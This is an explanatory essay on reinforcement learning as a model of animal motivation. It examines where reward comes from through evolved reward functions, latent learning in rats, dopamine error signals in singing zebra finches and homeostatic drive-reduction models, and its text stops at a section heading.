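# Reinforcement learning as a theory of animal and human motivation: its assumptions about reward and how to model without them

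## What reinforcement learning assumes about reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods by which a machine learns through trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games and video games. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to explain how a rat comes to press a lever, why a person takes one gamble over another, and what certain brain cells are doing at the time. Its account of learning is detailed and has fit the data well. It explains much less about reward itself, which a designer specifies for a machine but nobody specifies for an animal.

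### Agent, reward and value

An RL model divides the world into an agent, which chooses, and an environment, which is everything the agent deals with. Time runs in steps. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ (the rat is at the lever and the light is on) and the agent takes an action aₜ (it presses). The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and emits a number rₜ₊₁, the reward. A rule fixes that number, the reward function:

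rₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In reinforcement learning, reward is the number a modeller assigns to an outcome, such as a drop of juice or a food pellet, rather than the outcome itself. A modeller might assign 1 to a drop of juice, −5 to an electric shock and 0 to a second in which nothing happens.

The agent's task is to make the long-run sum of reward as large as it can, with later reward counting for less. RL calls this sum the discounted return:

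Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, writes that discounting is needed because the sum of future rewards could otherwise be infinite, and that it also fits behavior, since people and animals prefer earlier rewards to later ones.

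The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on, averaged over whatever may happen:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

So reward is what arrives now, and value is a forecast of everything still to come. The agent starts without good forecasts and improves them by comparing each one with what follows. The gap between the two is the prediction error, δ, and a learning rate, α, sets how much of the gap each experience closes:

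δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

(Some authors, Niv among them, write rₜ for the reward that appears here as rₜ₊₁. The difference is bookkeeping.)

Suppose a monkey sees a light, receives one unit of juice, and the trial ends. The juice counts as a reward of 1, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the light's value starts at 0. On the first trial the prediction error is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.1. On the second the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trials the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after ten trials and 0.88 after twenty. Once the monkey fully expects the juice, the error is zero and it learns nothing more from receiving it. If the experimenter instead withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error is −0.65 and the value falls to about 0.59.

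Psychologists had most of this before computer scientists did. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model made learning depend on surprise, and it gives exactly the numbers above for a single cue followed at once by juice. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of modern RL, added the middle term, γV(sₜ₊₁), which lets a cue gain value from the cue that follows it. Suppose a tone now sounds one step before the fully trained light. No juice arrives between the tone and the light, so the reward on that step is 0. The prediction error is still 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the tone's value rises to 0.09 on the first pairing. Niv's everyday example of value learned this way is money, which people learn to want because it predicts food, shelter and much else.

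The chain has to end at an event to which the reward function assigns a number directly. The Rescorla-Wagner model has a corresponding quantity, λ, which reflects the worth of the outcome. Neither theory derives this number, so the modeller has to supply it.

To predict choices, a model keeps a value for each action in each state, Q(s, a), learns it from the same kind of error, and converts the values into probabilities. For two levers a common rule is

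p(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right)))

where β sets how strictly choice follows value. If the left lever's value has reached 0.65, the right lever's stands at 0.10 and β is 3, the model predicts a left press about 84 per cent of the time. Only the difference between the values matters here, and β multiplies it. If all values start at zero, a modeller who doubles every reward and halves β gets identical predictions. The unit of reward is therefore arbitrary, and no amount of choice data from such a task will recover it.

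### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", without much loss, as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal, a single number received at each step. This claim, known as the reward hypothesis and quoted in full by Bowling, Martin and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, extends the formalism to all goals. Wanting to get out of a maze becomes a reward of −1 for every step spent inside. Wanting to win at chess becomes +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Wanting to stay fit and wanting to see one's friends must both be scored on the same scale.

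Researchers disagree about how firmly to hold the reward hypothesis. In the slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the hypothesis as a device for organising thought that the field came to treat as a presupposition. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (Skalse and Abate) argues that it fails for some tasks, such as those with several objectives or an aversion to risk. Bowling and colleagues set out to specify exactly when it holds, and they answer with five axioms about preference.

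That argument is about what a reward function can express, and it leaves open whether any animal has one. A sum of rewards might express an animal's goal perfectly even if nothing in the animal computes a reward, just as equations can describe the path of a thrown ball without the ball solving them.

Reward also does not mean pleasure. It is whatever number the model maximises, and whether that number tracks a feeling is a separate question. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which the separation of reward from pleasure and pain was a main theme, though the two disagreed about exactly how reward relates to them. Taha illustrates the separation with an athlete who bears pain in training for the sake of later success. But the pain could also be counted as a reward of −1 and the success as a reward of +2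 one step later. At γ = 0.9 the return is then 0.8, so the athlete trains even though pain is a negative reward. The example therefore shows only that return differs from immediate reward.

### Four assumptions

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) identifies four assumptions about reward in RL as a theory of animal motivation. Rewards originate in the environment, the agent senses them through a dedicated input channel, they are "not fungible", and they are typically one-dimensional.

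In engineering, the designer defines the reward. Someone training a self-driving car, for example, rewards it for reaching the destination quickly and penalizes it for breaking traffic laws. No one assigns rewards to an animal in the wild. An apple has a taste and a certain amount of sugar, but the animal has to work out for itself how much that is worth. The theory requires an external reward, but in nature there are only things to see, taste and feel, a problem Juechems and Summerfield call the "reward paradox".

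The dedicated channel is easiest to see in their example of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A program that learns the game receives the change in score as a separate numerical input, alongside the picture on the screen. A person playing the game has only the picture, in which the score is a few digits that the player has to notice, read and care about. An animal is in the same position as the person, since the taste of food and the warmth of an embrace reach it through its ordinary senses, with nothing marking which part of the sensation is the reward.

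RL's defenders have a reply to both points. "Environment" is a technical term for whatever the agent cannot change at will, and Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward there for that reason. They add that an RL agent is not like a whole animal. On this reading, the agent's environment can include the animal's stomach and much of its brain. The reply is correct by definition, but biologists then have to find the part of the animal that computes reward and explain how it determines the values.

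"Not fungible" means that reward in a standard model disappears as soon as the agent has counted it. Juechems and Summerfield write that reward "once acquired" cannot go towards other assets, and it doesn't change what the agent can see or do later. Points in a video game work this way for a program that learns from them. Food and wages persist, because the body keeps the energy and the bank keeps the money, and what an animal has already gathered changes what it needs next.

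RL models typically attach one number to each action in each state, whereas an animal has to stay fed, watered, warm and on good terms with its group all at once. Some models, called multi-objective RL, keep several numbers separate, but they are the exception in work on animal choice.

### Storable and substitutable

Critics of RL use the word "fungible" for two opposite complaints. A thing is fungible if any unit of it can replace any other, as with banknotes. One complaint is that RL rewards are not fungible enough, because they cannot be saved up or exchanged. The other is that they are too fungible, because juice, warmth and company all become numbers in one sum, so enough of any of them makes up for a lack of the others. Both complaints can be right, and two plainer terms help separate them. Rewards are storable if they remain after receipt as an asset that changes what the agent can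 do or needs later. They are substitutable if enough of one kind makes up for a lack of another.

Substitutability and storability do not always occur together. To a program learning a video game, a point for eating a pellet is as good as a point for anything else, so points are substitutable, but the program cannot store them. Body fat can be stored, but no amount of it can replace water. Money is both highly substitutable and highly storable, which may be why it is a misleading model for everything else.

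A model that leaves out storage can fail to explain why an animal takes risks. Suppose a small bird at dusk has 6 units of energy and needs 10 to survive a cold night. One feeding site yields 3 units for certain, and another yields either 6 or nothing, with even odds. Both average 3, so an agent that only adds up food has no reason to prefer either. But at the safe site the bird ends the day with 9 units and dies, while at the risky site it has an even chance of ending with 12 and surviving. Juechems and Summerfield describe real birds that take risks over food at dusk to build up enough energy for a cold night. An RL modeller can accommodate this behaviour by including the energy store in the state and giving reward for survival instead of food. The energy then persists as part of the state, but the reward still lasts only for the moment in which it is counted.

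The assumption that rewards can substitute for one another fails in a different way. If each unit of food or water counts as 1, a day that brings five of each earns 10, and so does a day that brings ten of water and no food, but an animal that lives by the second plan starves. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that a scalar reward requires a definite ranking of every pair of experiences. It therefore cannot represent the goals of a person who has no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or for happiness and justice. Juechems and Summerfield raise a similar objection and hold that animals treat different assets as imperfect substitutes. However, they list this objection under dimensions and use "fungible" only for storage, so a reader who takes the word in its usual sense will misread their list.

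Rewards become substitutable one for one when modellers follow the habit of giving each event a fixed number and adding the numbers up. A scalar reward does not require this. A modeller could instead let the reward be the growth in whichever of two stores, food or water, is smaller. Starting from empty, ten units of water and no food would then earn 0, and five of each would earn 5.

### Why the laboratory makes the assumptions look harmless

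Much of the evidence for RL as a theory of animal motivation comes from experiments in which the experimenter restricts a monkey's water, sits it in front of a screen and gives it drops of juice for correct responses. RL's assumptions about reward are close to true in this setting. The experimenter, who is outside the animal, decides what each action earns. The juice comes from one spout and resembles nothing else in the session. Only one liquid is on offer, so reward needs only one dimension.

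A monkey working for juice becomes less thirsty as it drinks, but the session usually ends before this can distinguish a model that counts juice delivered from one that counts thirst removed. Suppose the monkey needs 200 ml to quench its thirst and each drop is 1 ml. Both models assign a value of 1 to each of the first 200 drops. At drop 201, the first still assigns 1 but the second assigns 0. Juechems and Summerfield point out that researchers normally stop the experiment once the animal is no longer thirsty enough to work, and until then treat its internal state as a "nuisance variable". In human studies, volunteers grow richer as they earn, but the analysis usually ignores this. Researchers will also most likely exclude a volunteer who neglects the task to check social media, and so pursues a kind of reward that the experimenter did not offer.

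It makes sense to hold a monkey's thirst roughly constant when studying how it learns from juice. The mistake is to then treat the results as support for the assumptions about reward. An experiment that removes every occasion on which those assumptions could fail cannot support them, however closely the learning curves fit. It supports the learning rule, given a reward that the experimenter has made simple.

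### What a model of this kind can claim

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the modeller is claiming, which papers do not always make clear. Saying that an animal maximises reward can mean that it behaves as if it did, that maximising reward would best solve the problem it faces, or that its brain computes rewards, values and prediction errors. Niv separates descriptive models, which capture behaviour as it is, from normative models, which specify the behaviour that would best achieve a given aim. She treats the brain's mechanisms as a separate question, following the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

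The as-if claim assumes the least. It treats the reward function only as a summary of choices, so the modeller need not say where reward comes from or how it is transmitted. It does assume that a single scale can represent the animal's preferences. If a monkey reliably takes juice over water, water over milk and milk over juice, no fixed set of three numbers will reproduce those choices. The model also needs the right states. If they leave out how much the animal has already drunk, the model predicts the same effort for the last drop as for the first. The main weakness of the claim is that it is too easy to satisfy. If the modeller assigns 1 to whatever the animal did and 0 to everything else, any behaviour maximises reward. An animal's choices therefore support an as-if model only when the modeller fixes the reward function beforehand or uses it to predict choices that played no part in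 fitting it.

The claim about the best solution depends on where reward comes from, because "best" means nothing until someone has defended the quantity to be maximised. The usual defence is that natural selection has shaped behaviour, so it is reasonable to expect something near the optimum for survival and reproduction. Storage matters here too, as the bird at dusk shows. So does whether one reward can substitute for another, because a plan that is optimal for a sum of food and water can be fatal to an animal that needs both. The route by which the reward signal arrives doesn't change the optimum. Niv regards a mismatch between animal and optimum as informative, since it may expose a limit on what the brain can compute, or show that the animal is optimising something other than what the model assumed. The second explanation should be used sparingly, because a modeller who answers every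 mismatch with a new reward function has returned to the as-if claim.

Only the claim about the brain depends on all four assumptions. Some tissue has to produce the number, some pathway has to carry it to the learner (the part of the animal that updates values), and if one prediction error is to train everything, there has to be a single number. If stores such as body water change what is rewarding, the tissue that computes reward needs access to them. Behaviour alone cannot establish any of this because different learning procedures can produce much the same choices, which is why Niv argues for recording from neurons. The best-known result of such recording is that the firing of midbrain dopamine cells resembles a prediction error, δ. The recordings can fit the learning rule very well and still leave the source of reward undecided, because a brain could compute δ faithfully from a reward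 that began as a taste, a fall in thirst or progress towards a goal adopted last week.

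## Deciding whether reward comes from the world, the body or the brain

An RL model cannot run without a reward function, so the modeller must first decide what that function describes. It might describe an apple, the change in an animal's body after it eats the apple, or an evaluation that the animal's brain computes. Each choice makes reward depend on different variables, and so predicts different behaviour.

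### The reward paradox

The reward paradox of Juechems and Summerfield rules out the apple as the source of reward, because nature does not assign it a score. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, likewise argues that the environment does not assign value even to food and water, which psychologists call primary rewards.

The animal also cannot learn all of its evaluations, so at least one must be in place before learning starts. If it had to learn that eating is good, it would need some further signal to learn this from, and it would then need another signal to learn that the first one was good, and so on without end.

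The body is another possible source of reward, and it may evaluate the same mouthful twice. Dayan treats sweetness as an early estimate of how nourishing a food is, which the gut can detect only after digestion. In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet food without nutrients gains value within a few trials and then loses it all, while a nourishing food that isn't sweet gains value slowly and ends up with the highest value. A modeller who gives an apple a single reward of 1 merges these two evaluations.

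### Calling the body part of the environment

RL's standard reply to the paradox is that the environment includes whatever the agent cannot change at will, even inside the body. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto count an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment. They draw the boundary by control rather than knowledge, since someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. Reward has to be outside the agent because it defines the agent's task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task.

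Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) redrew the usual diagram to match this reply, and *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) adapted their version. The usual diagram has two boxes, agent and environment, and a "critic" in the environment emits the reward. The new one has a large box for the organism, which contains the agent and an "internal environment" that includes the critic. When a thirsty rat drinks, sensations pass from the outside world into the internal environment, where the critic turns them into a reward and sends it to the agent. The agent sends back a decision to go on drinking, and the muscles turn it into an action. In this diagram, all reward is internal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) adds that psychologists use "reward" for the object, such as the water, so RL's "reward" would be better called a reward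 signal.

Juechems and Summerfield accept that hunger might count as external in this technical sense. They find it harder to say the same of the nervousness that stops a student from wanting a hamburger before an exam, or of a committed vegetarian's moral objection to meat, because moods and moral attitudes do not look like properties of an environment.

Sutton and Barto's rule handles the student better than this objection suggests. Nobody can switch off exam nerves at will, so under the rule they lie outside the agent, like the empty stomach. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto allow states to be "entirely mental or subjective", such as having just been surprised, so the modeller can add nervousness to the state and let the hamburger's reward depend on it. Without nervousness in the state, the learner cannot tell calm days from exam days. If a hamburger is worth 1 on a calm day and 0.2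 on an exam day, and one day in five brings an exam, the learner will settle on a value of 0.84 and go to the canteen just as readily on both.

The vegetarian is a harder case, because people sometimes reason their way into a conviction. If the agent does the reasoning, it has changed its own reward function, which the rule seems to forbid. A defender of the rule can answer that it forbids only arbitrary change. Someone may gradually come to find meat repugnant through months of reading, but cannot make it repugnant or delicious at will.

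This answer works, but it puts hunger, nerves and principles in the environment and leaves only a learning rule and its estimates in the agent. If each of the three has two levels, the modeller must choose eight rewards for the hamburger alone, and by choosing them freely can fit almost anything the eater does. The counter-example does not refute the formalism, but it shows that RL takes most of the psychology of wanting as given.

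Where the agent-environment boundary is drawn also affects what a neuroscientist should look for. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that engineers can assign the same pre-processing step to either the agent or the environment, and that this choice changes the optimal value function even though the problem is the same. Abel and colleagues list the boundary as an open question, since RL has no standard model of an agent. A claim to have found "the value signal" in a brain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parts of the brain count as the agent.

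### Reward functions that evolve

If an animal computes its own reward, something must have fixed the computation. Singh and colleagues name natural selection, and they state the idea precisely enough to simulate it. Take a learner, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments into which the animal might be born. A learner with reward function r lives out a life h in one of these environments, and a fitness function F, which stands for reproductive success, scores that life. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner has the highest fitness on average:

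r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The average is taken over the environments and the chance events within each life. There are two nested searches: selection compares reward functions across generations, and within each life the learner looks for actions that earn a lot of reward under the function it inherited. The learner never receives F.

The first experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their locations differ from life to life. Eating ends hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each life lasted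 75,000 steps.

Many reward functions beat the obvious one, which rewards the agent for not being hungry and ignores thirst because fitness depends only on hunger. The best gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, 0.5 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only and −0.05 for being both. (The first two matter little, since the agent is so rarely fed.) The gap of 0.04 between the last two acts as a penalty for thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, and performance peaked when the penalty was about 0.04. With some other reward functions the agent was thirsty far less often, but it spent so much effort on water that it ate too little. The best function reflects the fact that the agent has to drink in order to eat, which holds in every environment. The location of the water varies, so the agent has to learn it in each lifetime.

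In the second experiment, two boxes hold the food. After opening a box, the agent has to eat on the next step, while the box is half-open, or the food escapes. In one version the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent does in the first half of its life can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. For this version, the table compares the best of them with the best that depends only on whether the agent has just eaten.

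| Condition of the agent | Best reward function | Best fitness-based function |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward whenever a box is half-open, even if the box is empty. It therefore spends the early part of its life, when there is no food, opening boxes, and once food arrives it eats at nearly its full rate from the start. The agent with the fitness-based function still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food. Someone who didn't know the reward functions would probably call the first agent playful.

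The best reward function can differ from fitness because the learner is limited. An agent beside a closed box that picks at random among its six actions has a 1 in 6 chance of opening the box, but only a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and then eating. Rewarding it for opening the box therefore gives it six times as many opportunities to learn. With unlimited time, it would find the food without this reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of agents with such limits. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* lists short lifetimes and varying or changing environments among the conditions in which a search for better rewards is likely to help.

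Part of a reward function may even be there to suit the way the agent learns. Functions that gave a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise did badly in both experiments, and Singh and colleagues suspect that agents with these functions explored too little. If every ordinary step gives a negative reward, the estimated value of each action the agent has tried falls below zero, so untried actions, whose estimates are still near zero, look better. The small negative numbers in the table may therefore have more to do with these starting estimates than with the unpleasantness of hunger. Working out an animal's reward function from its behaviour is difficult for the same reason, because the function makes sense only together with the learner that uses it.

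In these simulations, the best reward function was bound to do at least as well as the fitness-based one, because the search included both. The new information is the size of the gap and the form of the best function. The researchers also chose which variables reward could depend on. If they had left out thirst, the search could not have found that it matters. And they tested every combination on a list, which natural selection does not do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to nature, in which nobody ranks the agents. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, hunts for food, and reproduces or dies according to its age and energy.

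### How far back the explanation has to go

Singh and colleagues decided that a meal adds 1 to fitness, much as an engineer decides that a pellet in a video game earns a point. This replaces the question of where reward comes from with the question of where fitness comes from. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon argue that every evolutionary answer has the same problem. Standard RL takes reward as given. Theories of bodily need derive it from setpoints, such as a normal body temperature, and attribute the setpoints to evolution. But natural selection requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain why persisting came to matter to anything. Hamidi and Deacon also think that giving an artificial agent a reward for curiosity doesn't help, because it only replaces one designed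 objective with another.

Hamidi and Deacon end the regress with a physical explanation. A bacterium uses energy to repair itself, whereas a candle flame uses up the conditions that sustain it. They favour a theory called autogenesis, in which one chemical process makes catalysts, another builds a container around them, and each supplies what the other needs to continue. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone setting a standard for it. They acknowledge that they have not shown how such a process would arise in a brain.

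How much a modeller has to explain about where reward comes from depends on the claim. To predict when a rat will stop drinking, a modeller needs to know the setpoint for body water but not how that setpoint evolved. Someone who claims that reward explains why animals have goals of their own has to explain where the reward comes from, and "evolution" alone is not a sufficient answer.

The objection becomes more practical when a modeller adds a reward for, say, exploring and attributes it to evolution. Without independent evidence, a modeller could justify any reward function this way. There is some such evidence for exploration. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort. Under certain conditions hungry rats would rather explore than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new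 places. A learned reward also fades unless the animal keeps encountering it together with the primary reward, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

In some experiments, animals appear to learn without reward. In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another found none until the seventh day, and before then was fed only later, in the home cage. The second group kept making many errors while the maze held no food, but made far fewer the day after they first found some. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik confirmed the effect in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points, where one group first found food on day 11. On day 12 those rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food every day. They had evidently been learning the maze without showing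 it, which psychologists call latent learning.

The simplest RL learner cannot do this. It passes value back one step per run, so the first meal raises the value of only the last choice, and the food would not affect the first of 14 choices until the fourteenth rewarded run. Variants that credit every choice in a run at once learn faster, but they also cannot learn anything about food until it appears.

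There are two possible RL explanations. The first is that the rats were "model-based" learners, which can store a map of where each turn leads without any reward, then use it to calculate values once they know where the food is. The second is that the rats found exploring rewarding. That would explain why they walked around an empty maze, but not why they suddenly improved, because values that come from novelty give no reason to hurry to the food box, so the map seems necessary even if exploring is rewarding.

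The rats clearly learned the layout without food. It is less certain that they learned it without any reward, because exploring may have rewarded them, and so may being lifted out of the maze at the end of a run. The experiments count against the idea that outside reward drives all learning, but they do not show where reward comes from or what made the food rewarding once it appeared.

### Birds that correct their own song

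A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises for weeks until it can reproduce it. It gets no food for singing it well. *Correctness is its own reward* concludes that such a learner must somehow construct an internal reward function that represents good performance and guides its corrections.

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), looked for signs of such a function in 26 birds. While a bird sang, a computer sometimes played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The team recorded 125 neurons in the midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the song system, and 17 of them responded to these errors. Their firing fell by 75 per cent on average after a distorted syllable, and rose by 77 per cent at the moment when a distortion could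 have come but did not. The team traced 14 cells to Area X, a region that birds need for learning song, and 13 of them responded in this way.

The responses resemble the prediction error, δ. Let a clean syllable count as 1 and a distorted one as 0. If the computer distorts a syllable 49 per cent of the time, the bird comes to expect 0.51, and a clean rendition produces an error of +0.49. If it distorts the syllable 20 per cent of the time, the error is only +0.20. Gadagkar and colleagues tried both rates on different syllables of the same song, and firing after clean renditions rose by 67 per cent at the higher rate and 22 per cent at the lower. The drops in firing after distorted renditions fit less well, because the predicted errors are −0.51 and −0.80 but firing dropped by much the same amount in both cases. Gadagkar and colleagues note that dopamine responses to missing rewards such as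 juice also scale weakly with the error.

These cells signal an error in response to the distorted sound only when the bird is singing. When the team played clean and distorted recordings of a bird's own song to it while it was not singing, the cells responded equally to both. If the noise were an ordinary punishment from outside, something the birds disliked whenever they heard it, the cells should have responded differently to the distorted recordings.

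Those birds already knew their song. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six juveniles that were still learning. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old, by which age they would normally have memorised the tutor's song. The team measured dopamine in Area X as the birds practised. For each of 25 syllables, it scored every rendition by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after renditions that were closer than recent ones and fell after those that were further away.

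A prediction error depends on recent attempts as well as the current one, which helps to identify the dopamine signal. Suppose a rendition scores 0.7 when recent ones have averaged 0.6, giving a prediction error of +0.1. Weeks later, when the average has reached 0.8, the same rendition gives −0.1. A signal that measured only the mismatch with the goal would be the same on both days. Kasdin and colleagues found that dopamine depended positively on the current rendition and negatively on earlier ones, as a prediction error should.

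Kasdin and colleagues measured each rendition against the song that the bird ended up singing, which is a weakness. If dopamine strengthens whatever the bird has just sung, the song will drift towards the versions that happened to bring more dopamine. Renditions closer to the final song would then tend to come with more dopamine even if the bird compared its singing with nothing. Another of their findings partly answers this objection by linking the signal to the tutor's song. When a bird was adopting a feature of its tutor's syllable, renditions with that feature came with more dopamine than those without it.

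They also found that the song later moved in the direction that had brought more dopamine, but they leave it to experiments that raise or lower dopamine in juveniles to show whether it causes this change. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, have since used light to block dopamine signalling in adults at the start of a song sequence, and the learned song gradually deteriorated. Dopamine at the start of a song is therefore necessary for maintaining it. Maintaining a song is different from evaluating each syllable, so whether dopamine drives learning remains open.

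Kasdin and colleagues take the finches as evidence for RL, and the data favour their reading, even though nothing outside the bird rewards it. If reward is the closeness of the sound to a remembered song, the rest of the theory is unchanged, and it correctly predicts that recent performance will matter. But this keeps the learning rule by giving up external reward. It also complicates the evolutionary account, because the reward function now includes a memory of another bird's song, which no finch inherits. A finch can inherit at most the tendency to memorise a song early in life and to treat a match as good. People may do something similar when they set themselves a goal.

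### What the modeller has to write down

The usual formula R(s, a, s′) allows all of this to disappear into the letter s. It is safer to write the parts separately. Let o be what the animal senses after it acts, i its internal state, and m any standard that it has memorised, such as the tutor's song. Then

rₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ₊₁, iₜ, iₜ₊₁, m)

The modeller first lists the variables in i and m. A variable belongs there if changing it alters how rewarding the same sensation is. Hunger and exam nerves both qualify, because each changes how rewarding a hamburger is. The rat's map of the maze belongs in the learner, because it changes what the rat expects to find but not how rewarding the food is. Each variable in i and m also needs a rule for how it changes, since without one the modeller can adjust it after the fact to explain any choice.

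The next step is to specify the rule f, which has to produce a number from quantities that the animal could plausibly register. In Singh and colleagues' first simulation, f is a table of four numbers. For the finch, f measures the distance between two sounds, and nobody yet knows which circuits compute it. For food and water, modellers commonly count a fall in bodily need as reward.

Finally, the modeller states which parts the animal inherits and which it acquires, because the predictions differ. A finch chick raised by a tutor other than its father would still sing its father's song if finches inherited the song itself, but will sing the tutor's song if they inherit only the tendency to copy.

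## Building a reward function from bodily needs

The idea that a fall in bodily need is rewarding is older than reinforcement learning. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need, such as a lack of water, creates an internal push to act, called a drive, and that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. This drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, then lost support as experimenters found rewards that seemed to meet no need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) revived the theory as a reward function for RL. This model handles some of the old objections much better than others.

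### From deficits to reward

The modeller begins by listing the variables that the body keeps within limits, such as water, energy and temperature. The internal state H is the list of their current levels, and H* is the list of setpoints, the levels that the animal acts to restore. The drive D measures how far apart the two lists are:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

In words, the modeller raises each deficit to the power n, adds up the results and takes the m-th root of the total. An outcome K, such as a drink, moves the state from H to H + K, and reward is the resulting fall in drive:

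r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴) = √337, or about 18.4. The table gives the reward for one unit of food or water in this condition and two others. A deficit of −1 means a surplus of 1.

| Event | Deficits before (food, water) | Deficits after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
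| Drinks one unit | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 18.36, 12.73 | 5.6 |
| Eats one unit | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 18.36, 16.49 | 1.9 |
| Drinks one unit when not hungry | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 16, 9 | 7 |
| Drinks one unit when not thirsty | 3, 0 | 3, −1 | 9, 9.06 | −0.06 |

Drinking is three times as rewarding as eating, although the animal's water deficit is only one unit larger than its food deficit, because the fourth power makes the largest deficit dominate. Hunger reduces the reward for the same drink by a fifth. Drinking beyond the setpoint gives a very small negative reward while the animal is hungry, but the reward would be −1 if the animal lacked nothing.

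Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 because these reproduce some well-known findings. If an experimenter keeps raising the number of lever presses required for a meal, rats keep pressing longer when the portion is larger or when they are hungrier. One need can also suppress interest in another, as when hunger reduces sexual behaviour or a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Other exponents lose these effects. With m = n = 1, the drive is the sum of the deficits, so a unit of water gives a reward of 1 whether the animal is very thirsty or nearly satisfied. (The 2014 paper mistakenly describes m = n = 1 as Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. That distance requires m = n = 2, as in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the framework by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025).) The findings are only qualitative, though, and many pairs of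 exponents fit them equally well.

The same exponents make the agent avoid risk, because each further unit brings less reward than the one before. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a strength, but it leads to the wrong choice for the small bird at dusk that has 6 units of energy and needs 10. With a single need, n = 4 and m = 2 make the drive the square of the deficit. The safe site's 3 units cut the drive from 16 to 1, a reward of 15. At the risky site, finding 6 units overshoots the setpoint by 2 and gives a reward of 12, while finding nothing gives 0, for an average of 6. A bird that maximises expected reward therefore chooses the safe site, ends with 9 units and dies. Moving the setpoint doesn't help, because under any bowl-shaped drive a guaranteed amount does at least as well as a gamble with the same average. The modeller has to add the threshold separately, for instance as a sudden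 jump in drive for a bird that ends the day below 10.

The 2025 review goes further and describes the model's values as compatible with prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose between gambles. The model does weigh losses more heavily than gains, as people do. At a deficit of 4, losing a unit gives a reward of −9, while gaining one gives only 7. But in prospect theory people typically seek risk when they face losses, and this agent does not. A certain loss of 2 units gives it a reward of −20, while an even chance of losing 4 or nothing gives −24 on average, so it takes the certain loss. Keramati and Gutkin had already listed this asymmetry between gains and losses among the things their model did not yet explain.

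### Why collecting reward keeps the body stable

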